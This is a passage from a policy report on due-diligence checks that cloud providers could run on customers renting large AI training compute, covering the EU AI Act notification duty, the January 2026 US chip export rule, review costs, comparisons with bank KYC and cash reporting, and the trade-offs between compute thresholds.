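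When cloud capacity is resold, its operator may get no advance notice of the end customer's order. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that Nebius's machines also appear on various marketplaces. If a reseller reserves 4,000 chips for a year, the operator learns of that order well in advance, but not of the order from the company that will train on them. The reseller would need its own trigger for checking that company.

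### The EU's duty to notify before training

The EU already requires notice based on planned compute, though from developers rather than cloud companies. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP or after the developer learns that it will, according to the Commission's online copy of *Article 52*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate a model's total training compute before a large run starts, since they allocate compute in advance. This makes it hard for developers to argue that they can't know the total until training is nearly over. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission. If it isn't, they should keep monitoring actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, in case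 later training takes the total over the threshold.

The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer calculated it. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and doesn't pose the risks the Act addresses, but its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument.

But the duty to notify doesn't require a developer to wait for an answer before training. If the developer in the example plans to go slightly over 10^25 and makes its estimate the day before it starts, it could send the notice about two weeks into the run, with nearly a fifth of the work done. The early notice helps the Commission prepare to supervise a model before release, but doesn't give it a chance to approve the run. SB 1047 would have come closer to an advance check by requiring the operator of a cluster to assess the customer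 before each use on that scale.

Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Enforcement is too recent to show whether developers notify on time. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models concerned, which could show who has notified but not necessarily how early.

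The EU's approach shows that a government can write a workable legal duty around expected compute. It is weaker evidence that such a duty works on customers who want to hide, because they can simply not notify the regulator. Cloud companies' records would help, and Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could confirm whether developers are complying with such reporting duties. If a customer reserved 7 million H100-hours without a matching notice, the regulator would know whom to question, though the reservation wouldn't prove a violation because the customer might be serving a finished model.

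### Plans that change

If checks start early, providers will investigate some training runs that never happen. A developer looking for 4,000 chips may ask three providers for quotes and sign with one, or with none if it can't raise the money. If each request triggers full checks, all three providers investigate the same run. A provider could instead ask a few questions at the quote stage and do the remaining checks once the customer signs or pays a deposit. Governments could also let a customer reuse a recent check at another provider, as long as the customer's owners and plans hadn't changed.

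Delay is the more expensive mistake. Leaving 4,000 H100s idle for two weeks costs about $3.7 million at the October 2026 transaction price, nearly a fifth of the cost of the whole run. The customer would normally bear that cost, because AWS doesn't let customers cancel its blocks, and Google charges for reserved capacity from the start date whether or not the customer uses it. It would be fairer to make the provider finish its checks before the customer starts paying, or move the start date if it can't.

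Basing checks on billed use avoids most of the problems of checking before a training run, because the provider has an accurate total of the hours used and doesn't have to guess whether a project will go ahead. But by the time the bill arrives, the provider can do little about the work already done.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model stopped at 60% of its planned compute is only about three and a half months of progress behind the finished one, and a model stopped at 23% is about ten months behind. These figures probably understate the gap, because developers usually adjust the training settings towards the end of a run to get the best results. Even so, a customer whose check ends on day 44 may already have most of what it wanted.

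The triggers work reasonably well together. Cloud providers could check most large customers when they reserve compute, and could use projected usage to decide when to check those who rent by the hour or keep extending their rentals. Bills would then show whether customers had kept to their declared plans.

### Access during a review

A provider could let a new customer use a small part of its order while it makes its checks. With 500 of the 4,000 chips, the developer could install its software and run tests, but in two weeks it would use only 168,000 chip-hours, or 2.4% of what the training run needs. That seems a small risk to take to save an honest customer from losing two weeks.

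If the review starts during the run, the provider could cap further use at the hours left below the boundary. A developer that has used 500,000 hours when the checks begin has another 500,000 left. At full speed, it would use these in just over five days and then have to pause for nearly nine. It could instead continue on about 1,500 chips for the full two weeks, though resizing a cluster mid-run takes some work.

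The cap should be in accelerator-hours, because a spending cap would let customers with large discounts use more compute. A spending cap also would not limit the use of chips that a customer has already paid for.

The provider also needs a deadline for reviewing a customer who has provisional access. Without one, it could keep the customer's compute capped indefinitely, which amounts to refusing full access without giving reasons. But if full access resumes automatically after two weeks, a customer with something to hide has an incentive to answer slowly. The deadline could pause while the provider waits for a document from the customer, but not while it waits for its own staff.

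### What happens to the run when checks fail

Stopping a training run doesn't normally destroy it. Chips fail so often in large clusters that developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can restart. At the failure rate given earlier for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a cluster of 4,000 would have a failure about every 12 hours. Google recommends its spot machines, which it can take back at any time, for distributed training that can tolerate faults. A customer stopped by mistake could therefore resume later and lose little except time.

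A customer stopped for good reason can still resume training if it has copied a checkpoint to another provider. A model with 300 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 600 gigabytes. Copying that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 80 minutes, so a day's notice before closing the account would give the customer plenty of time to do it.

The provider's response should depend on why the check failed. If a customer is late with a document, the provider could pause the chips, keep the files and let the customer resume once the document arrives. If the provider finds that the customer is a front for a company it may not supply, it could stop the chips and block downloads at the same time, without warning. The provider would then need legal authority to hold the files while the customer appeals, because they may be worth millions of dollars and the provider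 could be wrong.

If the customer fails the checks when they end on day 44, someone also has to pay for the remaining 29 days, which are worth about $7.6 million. A provider that has to refund this money and can't quickly find another customer has a strong reason to approve the current one. If it rejected the customer before signing, it would lose only a prospective sale.

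## What enhanced checks would ask and what they would cost

To finish its checks before a customer signs, a provider must decide in advance what to ask. Suppose a two-year-old company in Toronto wants to rent 4,000 H100s for 73 days, at a cost of about $19 million, to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. No existing rule contains a complete list of questions for such a customer, but a provider could take most of them from banking and export control.

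| Part of the file | What the provider would ask for or do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Names of everyone who owns 25% of the company or controls it, and of its ultimate parent, checked against company registries | Banking; the ultimate parent also matters in existing compute rules |
| Source of funds | Investment agreements, accounts or loans that explain where the $19 million comes from | Banking |
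| Intended use | Whether the chips will train or serve a model, and the size and dates of the run | Newly proposed; existing compute rules mostly cover prohibited uses, such as weapons |
| Models and weights | Where the company will store the weights, and who may copy them | Existing compute rules limit some transfers; asking every large customer is new |
| Subcontractors and onward access | Outside firms and people who will log in, and anyone who will sublet the chips | Existing compute rules |
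| Sanctions screening | A comparison of all these names with government lists | Banking and export control |
| Renewal | A fresh confirmation every year, and after a change of owner or a much larger order | Banking; the trigger based on compute is new |
| Escalation | A senior employee decides difficult cases, and the provider reports serious ones to the government | Banking; newly proposed for compute |

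The provider learns most by comparing the answers with each other. A company that has raised $40 million could plausibly spend $19 million on one training run, but if it has raised only $3 million, someone else is paying and may be the real customer. If the company says it only wants to adjust a small downloaded model, its order is far too large.

### The January 2026 chip rule

One US rule already requires several of these answers. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has decided case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Before then, its default was to refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions.

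The exporter has to get a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. Those procedures must keep military users, weapons programmes and listed companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter also has to list any intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to a user the licence doesn't disclose, or without BIS's authorisation. The application must also describe the recipient's physical security.

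An application for eight chips needs the same certifications as one for 10,000, so the rule shows what a detailed check might contain but not where a tier should start. Its list of countries is also shorter than the one in the remote access rule and wouldn't cover a remote user in Lebanon with no foreign parent company.

The exporter relies on the recipient's answers, and the recipient relies on its own customers' answers. BIS plans to confirm relevant parts of the certifications routinely, but a false name given by a remote user in a Chinese data centre would be hard for anyone in the United States to spot.

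Freifeld (2026) reported on 4 February, in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump administration*, that the US government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not accepted the KYC requirement as drafted. The report relied on one unnamed source. By the end of that month, Nvidia had a licence for a small number of chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* later reported that ten companies had permission to buy the chips but none had received any.

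ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips in the summer, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). That was about seven months after the rule took effect, but the Chinese government was also restricting purchases, so the delay is weak evidence of how long the KYC work took. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

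BIS expected the rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in part of a form, but it can't include the time needed to collect a foreign company's KYC procedures and a list of its remote users.

### What the answers can establish

A careful check can establish who the customer is and, where company registries are reliable, who owns it. It can also show whether the customer's money, staff and order match what it says about itself.

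An enhanced check can't establish what the customer will do later. The Toronto company could answer every question honestly, train its model, run out of money and sell the weights to someone the provider would have refused. The January rule deals with this by requiring assurances about future transfers. BIS can enforce these assurances, but it can't tell from them whether the recipient will keep its word.

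A check also can't establish what the model will be able to do, because the model doesn't exist yet. A government that wants to know the model's capabilities has to test it after training.

Customers can also submit genuine documents that belong to someone else. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, warned the Commerce Department that attackers would use stolen identities to get through identity checks. It cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that the market in such identities would grow to meet demand. Stolen identities are a bigger problem for automated signup than for a $19 million contract, where the provider's staff would normally meet the customer, though a front company with real directors could still get through those meetings.

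### Twenty minutes or a million dollars

The Commerce Department expected basic identification under its 2024 proposal to cost about $39 per new account, based on 20 minutes of a manager's time at $118 an hour, including overheads (Federal Register, 2024). It assumed that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers, each with 100 to 1,000 relevant new accounts a year. These ranges account for most of the gap between its low and high estimates of the total cost, $270,000 and $172 million a year.

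Account checks make up less than half of either total. In the high estimate, providers spend $71.5 million on checks and $72.8 million on updating their procedures. Small providers spread such fixed costs over fewer customers. A provider with 100 new accounts would pay about $105 per account, while one with 1,000 would pay about $46. These figures use the department's lower estimates for updates and annual certification and exclude the cost of setting up the programme.

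The department also estimated that a training-run report would take only 20 minutes, despite the detail required. It acknowledged that foreign resellers would have costs but didn't estimate them, and its tables don't include customers' time.

The i2Coalition called the department's estimates unrealistic. One of its members calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme, because existing signup systems can't validate identity documents. The department had estimated 80 hours, or $9,440. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to give providers at most a year to comply.

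If a provider spread $1 million over ten years, it would pay $1,000 per new account if it opened 100 a year, or $100 if it opened 1,000. The $1 million figure comes from one unnamed company that had a reason to oppose the rule. But the department's 20-minute estimate is believable only if software does most of the checking and the customer's ownership structure is simple.

### What banks spend on a review

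Banks' costs are a better guide to the cost of enhanced due diligence than to the cost of checks at signup. The i2Coalition cites a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. Banks reported that a single KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The coalition uses these figures to dispute the $39 estimate, but a bank's review usually covers much more than a cloud customer's name and address. It is closer to the file described above.

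The survey covered KYC reviews in general, so enhanced reviews may cost more than its average. But the figures are banks' own estimates, and Alvero and colleagues found that banks usually reported much higher regulatory costs in surveys than their behaviour implied.

Almost all the banks surveyed had KYC teams of 500 to 3,000 people, and most handled 2,000 to 4,000 cases a month. Even a team of 500 handling 4,000 cases a month would have about 20 hours of staff time per case, 60 times what the Commerce Department allowed, though such teams presumably do other work too.

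For a large compute customer, the delay would cost far more than the review. If 4,000 H100s stood idle for 31 days, the rental bill would be about $8.2 million. For 210 days, it would be $55 million, nearly three times the cost of the Toronto company's run. But $4,500 pays for only about 38 hours of work at the wage the department assumed, so most of a bank's review period must be waiting time. A compute provider could probably finish much sooner if it hired enough reviewers and customers had their documents ready.

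### Who would bear the cost

A start-up would probably suffer most from a long review, because it may have only a year or two of funding and no chips of its own to use in the meantime. It also has a short history, so the provider has less to check its claims against. A check costing $50,000 in total would equal 2.6% of the $1.9 million bill for 10^24 FLOP, but only 0.03% of the bill for 10^26.

Universities can usually explain their funding easily and have no shareholders. They would have more trouble with onward access, because research groups include visitors and partners elsewhere, and people join and leave every term.

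Foreign customers may have to translate documents and prove their ownership with records from registries that an American provider can't easily search. CCIA also pointed to European privacy law, and warned that foreign governments might demand resellers' records on dissidents and journalists. Like ITIF, the trade association NetChoice (2024) thought the checks would favour foreign competitors.

CCIA expected providers to withdraw many free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, because they couldn't afford to check every user. This is a reasonable objection to identifying everyone at signup, but it has little bearing on checks that apply only above a high compute boundary, because providers don't offer 4,000 H100s for free.

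### Twenty million cash reports a year

A low boundary is also wasteful if nobody uses the information it produces. The US Treasury has kept the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 since 1972. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

Banks, casinos and other businesses filed about 167 million reports from fiscal year 2014 through fiscal year 2023. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through the government's main portal. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems. Agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023, counting both the portal and those systems.

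GAO calculated from Treasury figures that each report cost about $3.40 to file, while some banks put the cost at $10 to $81. The 20.9 million reports filed in 2023 would have cost $71 million by the Treasury's figures, or $210 million to $1.7 billion by the banks'.

An unopened report can still be useful. Investigators mostly search the reports by name, and can't know which ones they will need. They can also read some details in the search results without opening a report. GAO estimated from a survey that 96% of agencies with direct access had used the reports since 2021, and that 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Many officials also valued the threshold because it pushes criminals into behaviour that banks can notice, such as structuring. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year.

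Other evidence suggests that many of the reports add little. About 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently from reports of suspicious activity. The tax authority's criminal investigators traced only about 35 new cases a year to cash reports between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one per half a million reports filed. Reports can also help with existing cases. In nearly 67% of the same agency's 2025 investigations, the main subject had associated cash reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. But that figure doesn't show how often the reports made a difference.

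Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%, and raising the threshold to about $73,000 to account for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90%. The lost reports would have been somewhat less useful than the rest. In 2023, investigators accessed 2.2% of reports below $50,000 and 3.4% of those above.

GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, and the Treasury agreed. Yet businesses filed about 21.5 million reports in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. The threshold had not changed by July 2026, when members of both parties pressed the Treasury to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs*).

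A compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP a year would produce thousands of files rather than millions, few enough for one agency to read them all. The greater concern is that nobody will revise the threshold. Inflation took about fifty years to reduce the real value of $10,000 sevenfold. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold falls sevenfold in less than eight years.

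Adding up transactions also creates work below the threshold. One large bank told GAO that it records who makes each cash transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones take the day's total above $10,000. A compute provider that adds up affiliates' use would likewise have to ask small customers who owns them.

### The trade-off at three boundaries

To compare boundaries, a government needs to know how many customers it would check, what each check costs, and how many of those customers are high-risk. A rough estimate exists only for the number of customers checked. The table uses the earlier scenario in which customers other than the five largest developers rent 4 million H100s, spread evenly across customers of different sizes.

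The other figures are assumptions. Each check costs $50,000, including the cost of the customer's staff time, lawyers and a short delay, and exposes half of the high-risk customers it reaches. A high-risk customer here is one hiding something that should lead the provider to refuse service, such as ownership by a listed company.

| Yearly boundary | Customers checked | Customers added by this step | Added cost | Added finds if 1 in 100 is high-risk | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
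|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 50 | 50 | $2.5 million | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 550 | 500 | $25 million | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5,550 | 5,000 | $250 million | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

If one customer in 100 is high-risk, lowering the boundary from 10^25 to 10^24 exposes 25 more of them, at $10 million each. If one in 10,000 is, the same step exposes one every four years, at $1 billion each. The general formula is:

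cost per high-risk customer found = C ÷ (p × d)

Here C is the cost of a check, p is the share of added customers who are high-risk, and d is the share of those high-risk customers that a check exposes. The number of customers cancels out because ten times as many checks cost ten times as much and expose ten times as many high-risk customers. If a government were willing to pay up to $100 million to expose one high-risk customer, it should lower the boundary only while at least one in 1,000 of the added customers is high-risk.

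That share probably changes with the boundary, but the direction is hard to predict. Lower boundaries bring in many ordinary software companies, which would reduce the share. But someone who knows the boundary has a reason to stay just below it, which would raise the share. A customer with a tenth of the compute may also be able to do less harm, which would reduce the benefit of exposing it.

The customer counts are uncertain too. If the 4 million chips were concentrated among the largest customers instead, the three boundaries would cover 180, 360 and 540 customers, and the last step would cost only $9 million.

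Closer checks on a few very large customers are cheap only if they are quick. In the table's scenario, the customers added at each step rent a million chips in total. If every check left those chips idle for 31 days, each step would cost about $2 billion, whether it added 50 customers or 5,000.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as high-risk customers become rarer. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. At the lowest boundary, if one customer in 1,000 is high-risk, the provider would flag about 111 honest customers and about three high-risk ones. Each of the 111 would need a second review or would wrongly lose access.

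A provider could save money by sorting customers first. Suppose it sent the 5,000 customers between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP a short questionnaire, at $500 each, and fully checked only the 10% with the strangest answers. This would cost $27.5 million, compared with $250 million for fully checking all 5,000. If one in 1,000 customers was high-risk and the questionnaire picked out 60% of those, the provider would expose 1.5 high-risk customers on average instead of 2.5, at about $18 million each instead of $100 million.

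If the questionnaire worked no better than chance, the provider would expose an average of only 0.25 high-risk customers, at $110 million per customer exposed, which is slightly worse than checking everyone. Random checks wouldn't quickly reveal how many high-risk customers the provider was missing. If one in 1,000 customers were high-risk, 300 full checks would cost $15 million and have only about a 14% chance of exposing any high-risk customers.
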